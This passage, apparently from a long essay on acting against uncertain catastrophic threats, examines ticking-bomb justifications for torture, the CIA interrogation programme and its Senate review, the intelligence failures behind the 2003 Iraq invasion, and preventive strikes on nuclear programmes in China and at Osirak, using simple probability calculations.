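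This figure replaces p × r in the decision rule from the first section. Someone who counts only lives could still accept the argument, since a 26% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 260 lives on average. Luban points out that a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth ten lives, so the same reasoning would let the police torture nine people for it, or torture a prisoner's child in front of him. The ticking-bomb story is persuasive because it weighs one guilty man's pain against the lives of a city. Once the probabilities are included, most of the people tortured have no useful information, and the argument sets no clear limit on torture.

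How often officials hold the wrong people depends on how widely they search. According to Scarry, by early 2004 the United States had detained about 5,000 foreign nationals as suspected terrorists and charged three of them with terrorism-related offences, and two of those three were acquitted. These figures give little support to 80% as a typical figure for the third condition, though they are not an error rate for interrogation, since a prisoner may know something without being chargeable.

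The real case that defenders of the argument cite most comes from Manila. In 1995 Philippine police tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker for weeks and learned of an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners and kill the Pope. Luban points out that when the police began, they had heard of possible threats to the Pope but knew of no specific al-Qaeda plot. They nearly killed the man before he talked, and for all they knew he had nothing to tell. They had also seized a laptop that held details of the airliner plot. The plot was real, but that does not make the decision to torture him sound.

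### Israel's experiment

Israel, facing a real threat, tried to create a limited legal exception for the use of force in interrogation. In 1987 a government commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, examined the security service, whose agents had been using force on suspects and lying about it in court. The commission endorsed a moderate measure of physical pressure and justified this by the criminal defence of necessity, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm.

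Dershowitz (2004) writes in *Tortured Reasoning* that interrogators usually put a smelly sack over the suspect's head, played loud noise, sat him in a painful position and shook him hard. He thinks this prevented some attacks but objects to its legal basis. The necessity defence is meant for a person caught in a crisis with no time to consult anyone, and, as in self-defence, a reasonable mistake can excuse him. If a permanent agency can use the defence, it could excuse one mistaken belief after another. The commission refused to extend the defence to the agents' perjury, which the agents considered just as necessary.

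Luban writes that by the late 1990s interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives. On 6 September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to use these methods. The judges acknowledged the danger, opening their opinion with attacks that had killed 121 people and injured 707 in under two and a half years. But they allowed that an interrogator prosecuted for using force in a true emergency might still plead necessity, and within weeks the attorney general issued guidelines on when he might decline to prosecute.

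This is strong evidence that an exception for emergencies spreads, because it spread under a democratic government that had openly tried to set limits. Dershowitz can fairly say that this case didn't test his proposal, because the commission and the judges had both rejected warrants.

### The memoranda of August 2002

The United States acted more secretively. On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, who headed the Justice Department office that issues binding legal advice to the government, signed two memoranda drafted largely by John Yoo. The first held that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. It also held that the ban on torture might not bind interrogators acting on the president's orders as commander in chief, and that necessity might excuse them. By this reasoning, the necessity defence grew stronger as officials became surer that a prisoner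 had the information, and as the attack became likelier and larger. This is close to the decision rule in the first section, but it leaves out the harm the interrogation might cause.

In the second memorandum, Bybee approved ten interrogation methods, including waterboarding, for one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. He relied on the CIA's statements that Zubaydah was one of al-Qaeda's most senior leaders and was withholding information about coming attacks. He warned that his advice might not apply if the facts were different.

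In George Washington University's *Martin Lederman*, Lederman, a former Justice Department lawyer, explains that the CIA wanted such opinions because, after the scandals of the 1970s, it had become extremely legalistic and feared being seen as criminal. The memoranda therefore worked rather like torture warrants issued by the executive, which Dershowitz had said could also serve if they were explicit. These approvals were explicit but secret, and the lawyers had only the CIA's account of the facts. The first became public in June 2004, when a newspaper obtained it, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month.

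FBI agents had already questioned Zubaydah without such methods, and he had identified Khalid Sheikh Mohammed as the planner of the 11 September attacks. In August CIA interrogators waterboarded him 83 times and, according to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*, shut him in boxes for nearly 300 hours. The CIA had justified the treatment as a way to get information about the next attack, but he never provided any. His interrogators still called it a success, because it gave them further evidence that he had not been holding anything back. By that measure, the method would have succeeded whether or not he revealed anything. General DeWitt had reasoned in the same way about sabotage on the West Coast. The CIA later concluded that Zubaydah had not even been a member of al-Qaeda.

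Fear of a second attack was reasonable in 2002. The weak part of the estimate was the claim about this particular man, and the officials who made it were also asking for permission to act on it.

### The Senate study

In March 2009 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began to examine the programme using some 6.3 million pages of the CIA's own records. Its report, the *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), is 6,700 pages long, and the public has seen a summary of about 500 pages.

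The CIA had told officials that it held 98 people, but the committee counted at least 119. Interrogators used the harsh methods on 39 of them between 2002 and 2008. At least 26 of the 119, or 22%, did not meet the standard for detention that President Bush had set in September 2001. Some early accounts, including McBride (2014), in *The Torture Program Even Bigger Failure Than We Thought*, wrongly described the 26 as a share of those tortured. McBride also reports that the agency kept most of the 26 for months after deciding that it should release them. The 26 included a man with an intellectual disability, whom the CIA held only to pressure a relative, and two people who had been sources for friendly intelligence services.

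The committee also checked the 20 successes that the CIA had most often credited to the harsh methods and judged every claim wrong in some basic respect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Graphic report on CIA interrogations, torture released by Senate panel* (2014), the agency had sometimes acquired the information earlier or could have got it from other sources. The methods regularly led prisoners to invent information, often without the agency realising. Seven of the 39 prisoners produced no intelligence at all. The newspaper's introduction to the document, *Senate committee report on CIA interrogations*, adds that the programme yielded nothing useful about an imminent attack. In six years, then, the programme produced no confirmed case like the ticking-bomb story.

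The CIA had responded to the study in June 2013 with a 136-page document. It accepted that it had been unprepared and had made serious mistakes, but denied that it had systematically misled the government. It maintained that prisoners who underwent the harsh methods later gave information that helped stop attacks and catch terrorists. John Brennan, the director, said in December 2014 that nobody could know whether other methods would have yielded the same information. That month the agency also published a note correcting its response, conceding, for example, that staff had sometimes used the methods without prior approval.

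Brennan's position undermines the fifth condition, that nothing gentler would work. If the agency cannot tell whether torture was needed even after using it for years, it could hardly have known beforehand.

Six of the committee's seven Republicans dissented. They had "no doubt" that the programme saved lives, as KEYT reported. They endorsed Brennan's description of the study, made before he became director, as "a prosecutor's brief" (MPR News, *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program*, 2014). Republicans had taken no part in writing it, and its staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved, partly because a criminal investigation was under way. The dissenters also argued that Zubaydah had been short of sleep when he gave the FBI some of his best leads, so the majority could not count these leads as obtained without coercion.

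The lack of interviews is a weakness, but cables written at the time are usually better evidence of what a prisoner said, and when, than what officers recalled after the programme had become notorious. If a prisoner gave the information before anyone used force on him, force didn't produce it, even if the officers now believe it did. The minority's point about sleep is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what counted as force.

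### Al-Libi's story about Iraq

Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan who had run a training camp in Afghanistan, was in American custody by the end of 2001. The FBI questioned him first, and then the CIA took charge of him and sent him to Egypt in early 2002. There he told his interrogators that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. He later said that the Egyptians had locked him in a small box for about 17 hours and then beaten him, and that he had made up a story to satisfy them.

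As early as February 2002, analysts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency noted that al-Libi could not name the Iraqis involved, the weapons or the place, and judged that he was probably misleading his questioners on purpose. In October, President Bush still told an audience in Cincinnati that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in bomb-making, poisons and deadly gases. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, gave the UN Security Council al-Libi's account, attributing it to an unnamed "senior terrorist operative". The invasion of Iraq began six weeks later. In January 2004 al-Libi took the story back, and the CIA soon recalled the reports based on it.

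The main argument for the war was Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Al-Libi's claim helped connect those weapons to an attack on an American city, which made waiting seem dangerous.

In the Australian case, a lie would have sent the police on one wasted trip. Nobody could check al-Libi's claim by going to look, and it fitted what his listeners already suspected. The claim became part of a threat estimate and helped to justify a war. The calculation about the six conditions treats a false answer as merely a waste of time, so a fair version would also have to include the chance that torture creates a false alarm.

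### The limit of 2015

President Obama banned the CIA's methods by executive order in January 2009, but a later president could have cancelled the order. In 2015 Senators John McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured when he was a prisoner of war, and Dianne Feinstein, who had led the study, proposed making the ban law. The Senate approved the proposal by 78 to 21, and Obama signed it in November as part of the annual defence act.

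Under this law, American agencies may interrogate prisoners in their custody or effective control only with methods listed in the Army Field Manual, which prohibits waterboarding. The FBI and other law enforcement agencies are exempt from the list, but not from the ban on torture. The defence secretary must review the manual every three years to make sure its methods do not involve force or the threat of force. Critics object that an appendix still allows interrogators to isolate some prisoners and limit them to four hours' sleep a night.

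Congress included no emergency exception or sunset clause in the limit and appears not to have repealed it since. In January 2017 President Trump said he believed torture worked but would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who disagreed. To bring back waterboarding, he would have needed Congress to change the law, or lawyers willing to revive the 2002 claim that such laws cannot bind a commander in chief.

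The limit might not have prevented al-Libi's false statement, because Egyptians questioned him in an Egyptian prison. The UN Convention against Torture should have prevented it, because the convention forbids sending anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds to expect he will be tortured. The United States had been bound by the convention since 1994.

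## Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and the 2003 invasion

On 20 March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq. Their leaders argued mainly that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying again to build a nuclear one. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and questioned its officials and scientists. It found some chemical munitions from before the Gulf War of 1991 but no nuclear weapons programme.

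Al-Libi's false story helped officials link Iraq with al-Qaeda, but the fullest official case about the weapons was a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. The White House published its main findings, the Key Judgments, in July 2003, and they are reprinted in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). In 2004 President Bush appointed a commission under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, to find out how the agencies had gone wrong. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's 2005 report, compares each claim with what the Survey Group found. The table adds the agencies' confidence levels from the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

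| Claim in October 2002 | Confidence | Written dissent | Survey Group's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | State Department | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 |
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes to enrich uranium | "Compelling evidence" | State and Energy Departments | The tubes were for rockets |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them | High for the weapons | None | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and had no mobile plants |
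| Iraq had chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 tons | High for the weapons | None | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991 and made no more |

### The aluminium tubes

As late as December 2000, US intelligence agencies wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to revive its nuclear program. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of strong aluminium-alloy tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the uranium-235. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for rockets.

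The Department of Energy was right that the tubes were for rockets, and the commission thought the CIA could have worked this out in 2002. The tubes had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as those in an 81 mm rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The army's specialists on conventional weapons told the CIA that the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets, but the specialists' two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

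The CIA had some grounds for suspecting that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. Tests at a government laboratory showed that they could be used to enrich uranium, though poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more than any country trying to get the bomb had ever run. Iraq had also asked for greater precision than a rocket seemed to need. The Survey Group attributed this to engineers who were under pressure to make the rockets more accurate and, fearing blame, tightened the specifications without working out the cause of the problem.

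The agencies that agreed Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme did so for incompatible reasons. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion, citing Iraq's purchases of other equipment and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The other agencies gave the African reports little weight. In the Key Judgments, the agencies mentioned in brackets that the department thought the tubes were probably not part of the programme, but the commission found that the phrase "most agencies" hid how far the reasons conflicted. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion, writing that Iraq's activities did not make a compelling case. One Energy Department analyst later told the commission that his department had not wanted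 to deny the revival just before a war.

The African reports depended largely on forged documents about a uranium sale by Niger. American officials had copies by October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly until March 2003, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, immediately saw that they were fakes. One document dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. Bush had told Congress in January, citing the British government, that Saddam had recently sought uranium in Africa.

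### Curveball

The claim about mobile biological laboratories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany and whom American officials called Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him describing laboratories on trucks that could evade inspectors. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. The Pentagon officers who passed on his reports considered themselves a "conduit" and did not try to check him because they thought that was the analysts' job.

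The analysts found his account detailed and technically sound, so the agencies called him "credible" in the estimate. They meant that the machines he described would work, but an ordinary reader would have thought they meant he was honest. Three other sources seemed to support him, with one report each. One of them took his story back in October 2003. The Pentagon had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts used it again in the October 2002 estimate and in Colin Powell's speech to the UN.

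There had been signs for some time that Curveball was unreliable. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks used. Analysts set this aside, and some speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. In the autumn of 2002 a German officer told the head of the CIA division that dealt with Germany that Curveball was "crazy" and might be inventing things. The division chief didn't think this mattered much, because he assumed the agency had other sources. That December one of his subordinates argued against relying on Curveball, but the CIA's main analyst on the subject defended him and won the argument.

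The division chief said he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, about the problem shortly before Powell's speech and mentioned it to George Tenet, the director, the night before. Both men denied this. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but found no evidence that anyone passed them to Powell, who was trying hard to remove weak claims from the speech.

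After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in Iraq in 1995, the year he said the programme began. He claimed to have witnessed an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. It thought he had lied to get permanent asylum. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* he had wanted to bring down Saddam.

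### Trucks, and estimates built on estimates

For several years the agencies had thought Iraq might have 10 to 100 tons of chemical agent. They based this figure mainly on gaps in Iraq's accounts of what it had made and used before 1991, and in effect assumed that whatever Iraq could not account for still existed. In October 2002 they raised the figure to between 100 and 500 tons and said Iraq had added much of it in the past year.

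Their new evidence was chiefly satellite pictures of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of this type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. The analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying such weapons again, then that so many trucks meant the army already had the weapons in its supply system, and then that Iraq must have restarted production. Each step depended on the one before, so an analyst who was 70% sure of each should have been only 34% sure of the last (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The agencies stated each new conclusion without carrying forward the doubts about the previous one, which the commission called "layering".

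The first step was wrong. The trucks could equally have been there to supply water or fight fires, and when analysts later re-examined the pictures of one important site, they saw routine maintenance. Traffic may not have increased either. In March 2002 the United States began photographing far more Iraqi sites, including depots it had rarely looked at before, so analysts saw more trucks.

The claims about different weapons also supported each other. A senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity, until Curveball's unreliable reports persuaded them that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The agreement of foreign intelligence services was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the services shared reports without naming the sources and some were unknowingly repeating each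 other.

### How the doubts got lost

The agencies did acknowledge some of what they didn't know. They said in the body of the estimate that they knew even less about Iraq's current nuclear programme than before the Gulf War, but this was on page 13, after they had twice said that the programme was reviving. The document ran to about 90 pages, and busy readers tended to rely on the Key Judgments.

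More doubts disappeared because the White House had asked in May 2002 for a paper it could publish, which officials drafted alongside the secret estimate. While trying to make the two consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's Key Judgments, and they cut more from the public version. The secret text opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, whereas the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began with "Iraq has continued". Its readers learned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that those specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts.

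They also could not check the original estimate. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents, asked the CIA for it and received 93 pages in June 2004, of which only 14 had any text. Nearly all of that text had first been released in July 2003, four months after the invasion and nine months after Congress authorised the use of force.

The president's daily intelligence briefs were worse. They were short, their headlines were sometimes more alarming than the articles underneath, and several articles based on one source looked like separate confirmations.

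### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, after Saddam stopped cooperating. On 8 November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspections resumed later that month. Before the inspectors left in March 2003, Hans Blix's teams, which were responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, made more than 700 visits to about 400 sites. They found a small number of empty chemical warheads and some missiles that could fly farther than the UN allowed, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of the missiles under their supervision. Three days after Powell's speech, they also searched the site where Curveball claimed to have worked and found nothing to support his story.

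On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), he also reported no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets, or of nuclear work in the rebuilt buildings that had worried US officials. Blix said he had no evidence of renewed chemical or biological programmes, but that Iraq still had questions to answer. He thought the main disarmament tasks would take months to finish. The invasion began 13 days later.

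After the inspections, an official could still honestly have believed that Iraq had some old chemical shells, but he had little reason to be confident in the most frightening claim, that it had a nuclear programme of the kind the CIA described. Suppose he was 80% sure that Iraq had hidden chemical weapons, and thought that the inspectors had an even chance of finding them if they existed. After the inspectors found none, he should still have been 67% sure (0.4 / 0.6). The nuclear programme would have needed thousands of centrifuges, which are harder to hide. If he had put its probability at 50% and the inspectors' chance of finding it at 80%, he should have lowered the probability to about 17% (0.1 / 0.6) when they found nothing.

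The Bush administration treated the inspections as a test of whether Iraq would confess, and it took Blix's complaints about incomplete cooperation as proof that Iraq had failed. Vice President Cheney had said in August 2002 that the return of inspectors would provide no assurance, and on 16 March he said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, recalling that the IAEA had underestimated Iraq before. CIA analysts reasoned similarly, writing in one memorandum that years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". The United States also had a large army waiting in Kuwait, which it could not easily keep there through the summer.

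### Why Iraq looked guilty

Saddam had encouraged the suspicion that Iraq still had banned weapons. According to the Survey Group, he at first tried to keep some of his weapons after the Gulf War, expecting the inspections to be brief and weak. When they turned out to be intrusive, he had the remaining stocks secretly destroyed in 1991. Iraq then had to account to the UN for weapons it no longer had, without reliable records of destroying them. It disclosed much more in 1995, after Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected. The disclosures showed how much Iraq had been hiding, so outsiders trusted its later denials even less.

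Saddam also had reasons to leave it unclear whether Iraq had banned weapons. He wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, which required Iraq to have none, but he also wanted to look strong to his own people and his neighbours, especially Iran. The Survey Group thought he hoped to resume work on weapons once the sanctions ended. Only a few advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons or stop work on them. Iraqi generals who had seen no chemical weapons still believed there was a plan to use them.

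American spies would have had great difficulty learning that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, since some of Saddam's own commanders did not know. The commission therefore accepted the agencies' starting assumption that Iraq probably kept some, but blamed them for requiring proof that it had none. General Groves had required similar proof about Germany's atomic program in 1942, but he sent a team to look for it and accepted what it found.

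### Error, inflation or a war already wanted

The commission blamed poor intelligence collection and analysis. Every analyst it interviewed denied having changed a judgment under political pressure, and it found no evidence that anyone had. The timing supports this finding for the biological weapons claim, because the agencies began raising that estimate in 2000, when Bill Clinton was president. But the commission did find a climate in which some analysts thought doubts would be unwelcome. Two analysts who pressed the CIA to correct its errors after the invasion said their managers had made them leave their unit.

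The analysts had a strong interest in denying that they had given in to pressure. Bush's order also did not authorise the commission to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence, so it could not say whether they had exaggerated it.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that officials' views probably influenced the 2002 estimate. It cites Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, the speed with which the agencies wrote the estimate, the number of dissents, and a separate intelligence operation that political appointees had set up in the Pentagon. It admits that this evidence suggests pressure without proving it. Some of the evidence is ambiguous, since many dissents could show that analysts felt free to disagree. The haste came from senators, who asked for the estimate on 9 September 2002 and wanted it in three weeks.

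There is better evidence that officials exaggerated what the agencies had told them. Kerr notes that Cheney said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones before the estimate existed. In July 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the agencies' work and also found no pressure to change judgments. In a second report, in June 2008, a majority of the committee found that politicians' statements about the weapons generally matched the intelligence but left out the disagreements. It also found that the intelligence did not support their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, and contradicted the claim that Saddam was ready to give terrorists weapons for attacks on the United States. In the 2002 estimate, the agencies had said only that Saddam might help al-Qaeda if he was desperate, and had expressed low confidence even in that.

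The exaggeration of the threat was clearer in Britain. In September 2002 Prime Minister Tony Blair published a dossier in which he wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. An official inquiry led by John Chilcot reported in 2016 that the intelligence had not established this. It found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text, but faulted the intelligence chiefs for not correcting his claim. The inquiry also concluded that Saddam posed no imminent threat in March 2003, that containment could have continued for some time and that the invasion was not a last resort.

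Some of the war's supporters also wanted it for other reasons. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told *Vanity Fair* in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction "for bureaucratic reasons", because it was the one argument everyone could accept. In July 2002, before either government had published its case, Blair wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." He said in 2009 that he would still have thought it right to remove Saddam if he had known Iraq had no such weapons, though he would have needed different arguments.

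These explanations are compatible. The analysts sincerely believed in the weapons, officials removed the doubts and added a link with al-Qaeda, and some officials would have favoured the war on weaker evidence. The events of early 2003 are the best evidence of how much each mattered. If the decision to invade had depended on the nuclear estimate, ElBaradei's report should have delayed the invasion by at least a few weeks. It had no visible effect, which suggests that by then the estimate was mainly a justification.

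### The cost, and the one-percent doctrine

About 4,500 American troops died in the war. Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely. Iraq Body Count, which compiles press and official reports, has recorded roughly 200,000 civilians killed by violence since the invasion. In a 2013 *PLOS Medicine* paper based on a survey of 2,000 Iraqi households, Amy Hagopian and colleagues estimated that about 405,000 more people had died by mid-2011 than would have without the war, with a range from 48,000 to 751,000. Brown University's Costs of War project calculated in 2023 that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on the wars in Iraq and Syria, and that veterans' care would bring the total to about $2.9 trillion by 2050.

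These figures allow a test of Cheney's one-percent doctrine, which Suskind presents as a guide to policy after 11 September, including the policy on Iraq. Take the loss from a nuclear explosion in New York as $5 trillion, Mueller and Stewart's figure, and assume that the invasion would remove all risk of an Iraqi one. A 1% risk is then worth

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

In December 2002 the White House budget director expected the war to cost $50 billion to $60 billion. At that cost, a 1% chance would almost have justified the war on financial grounds alone, even when treated as only 1%. At $1.8 trillion the required probability is 1.8 / 5, or 36%, and at $2.9 trillion it is 58%. Someone who treats the 1% chance as a certainty puts the benefit at $5 trillion and would invade at any of these costs. The doctrine therefore removes any reason to look closely at the cost, which officials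 underestimated by a factor of more than thirty. Counting Iraqi lives raises the required probability much further.

The invasion could also have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. In the 2002 estimate, the agencies wrote that Saddam seemed for now to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably attempt them if he feared an attack that threatened his regime. Invading Iraq was the surest way to cause that fear. In the decision rule, this risk is q, the chance that the action backfires, and it sets a minimum for p however large the loss. Saddam turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction to attack with, but the war led to an insurgency from which a new enemy, Islamic State, grew.

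There was also little need to hurry. The agencies thought that Iraq probably could not make a bomb before 2007 unless it obtained nuclear material abroad, in which case it might need several months to a year. They thought it much less likely that Iraq could produce enough material itself between 2005 and 2007. Continuing inspections for a few more months would have reduced the benefit of acting only slightly, and might have shown that there was no reason to act.

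### When a mistaken war is rational

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, then political scientists at Yale, argues that a government can attack a harmless rival even if nobody misjudged the evidence or misled others. Most of the explanations above assume that somebody did. In the paper's model, a rival decides whether to arm in secret, and a stronger state decides whether to attack before the weapons are ready. If the stronger state could see everything, there would be no war, because the rival would know that building weapons dangerous enough to be worth a war would bring an attack, and so would not build them. War becomes possible when a rival might arm without being caught.

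A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the rival gains 100 if it gets the weapon, and the stronger state loses 100. The rival gives up 5 to arm. A preventive war always stops the programme, but the rival loses 60 and the stronger state loses 20. Inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a programme that exists, and they never raise a false alarm.

If the stronger state attacks only when it has proof, the rival gains on average by arming:

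0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 15

The stronger state therefore cannot safely promise to wait for proof. But if it always attacked without proof, the rival would have no reason to arm, and the attacks would be pointless. The only stable result is for both sides to be unpredictable, with the rival arming one time in three and the stronger state attacking three times in four when inspectors find nothing.

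Of every six such rivals, two arm and the inspectors catch one of them, so one of the five they do not catch is arming. An attack on any of the five has a 20% chance of preventing a loss of 100 and causes the stronger state a loss of 20, so it breaks even. Four out of five of these attacks hit a state that was not arming. If war causes the stronger state a loss of only 10, nine out of ten attacks do. Debs and Monteiro write that preventive wars are most likely to hit innocent targets when they are effective and the attacker loses little.

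In the model's account of Iraq, the United States feared what Saddam could do with a nuclear weapon, could not be sure that he wasn't building one and expected to defeat him easily. The model explains why a powerful country might attack on ambiguous evidence, and why a weak one might be unable to prove that it has no weapons programme. But it assumes that the stronger state estimates the cost of war correctly and treats a clean inspection as evidence against a programme, and the Bush administration did neither.

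In the same model, raising the inspectors' chance of detecting a programme from 50% to 70% lowers the rival's average gain from arming to 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 − 5 = −17. The rival is then worse off if it arms, so the stronger state has no reason to attack without proof. In early 2003 the inspectors were back in Iraq and learning more each week, so the chance of detecting a programme was rising. On 17 March, with the invasion imminent, the UN ordered them to leave.

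## Attacking nuclear programmes before they produce a bomb

Instead of invading to stop a suspected nuclear programme, as the United States did in Iraq, a government can bomb the reactor or enrichment plant and leave the rival's regime in place. This is usually much cheaper and less destructive, so under the decision rule a lower probability of a bomb would justify it, provided that the strike delays the bomb and does not start a larger war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026. The United States also considered striking China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s but decided against it, so the Chinese case shows what happened after a feared bomb was built.

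All four countries had real nuclear facilities, unlike Iraq in 2003. But the attackers had to guess how close the rival was to a weapon, whether it had decided to build one and what it would do with it.

### China, 1961–64

American officials had reasons to fear a nuclear China. Mao Zedong had fought the United States in Korea and gone to war with India in 1962. In 1957 he had remarked that if a nuclear war killed half of mankind, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. The main study of the episode, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), describes officials discussing air strikes, sabotage by agents from Taiwan and joint action with Moscow. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was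 not interested.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful argument against a strike. In April 1964 he concluded that a successful attack would put the Chinese plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years. He expected China to use a small arsenal mainly for prestige and to deter an attack, since the United States would remain far stronger. In terms of the decision rule, he thought that the loss was smaller than his colleagues assumed, that a strike could prevent a smaller share of it, and that the risk of a wider war was serious.

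On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack on its nuclear plants. They left open attacking the plants if war with China broke out for another reason.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had seen the test site being prepared, but in August they had thought a test unlikely before the end of the year. They expected China to use plutonium and believed there was a plutonium reactor at Baotou. The fallout showed that the bomb contained uranium-235. It came from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts had not expected to produce it so soon. A raid aimed only at the supposed reactor would have missed the source of the bomb's uranium.

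On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It kept a small arsenal for decades, and in 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing. The fear that other countries would follow China was better founded, because India tested a device in 1974 and China later helped Pakistan build its bomb. The worst fears about China's behaviour were wrong, though one peaceful outcome cannot prove that the danger was small. Bombing the enrichment plant at Lanzhou would probably have given Mao a stronger reason to want the weapon.

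### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said that Iraq intended to use the reactor to make atomic bombs to drop on Israel. It also said that the reactor would start up within weeks or months, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

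Israel did not expect an Iraqi bomb for several years, so this was a preventive attack. Begin argued for acting at once because Israel would soon be unable to strike without poisoning a city. This claim about how fast the benefit of acting would fall was more specific than most such claims. Even so, the heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had opposed the raid.

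On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection. The United States voted for the resolution and briefly withheld some fighter aircraft from Israel.

For years many people regarded the raid as a model success, and it now comes up in debates about stopping AI development by force. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, challenged the view that the raid had succeeded in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006). He pointed out that Iraq would have needed a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel before it could make a bomb. He saw no evidence that the raid had delayed the Iraqi bomb and thought it might have sped it up.

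*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on interviews with Iraqi scientists and other new Iraqi sources. It concludes that the 1981 raid closed off one route to a bomb and pushed Iraq onto a slower one, but also led Iraq to start a funded weapons programme. Before the raid, Iraq had been interested in a weapon but had no organised programme to build one, and French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert material from the reactor unnoticed. After the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention, and Jafar ran a secret effort to enrich uranium.

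People often illustrate this with figures from Khidhir Hamza, an exiled Iraqi nuclear scientist, who said in 2003 that Iraq's programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza is a poor witness, since he wrongly told Congress in 2002 that Iraq was well on its way to a bomb. But inspectors after 1991 found a programme far larger than the one Iraq had in 1981.

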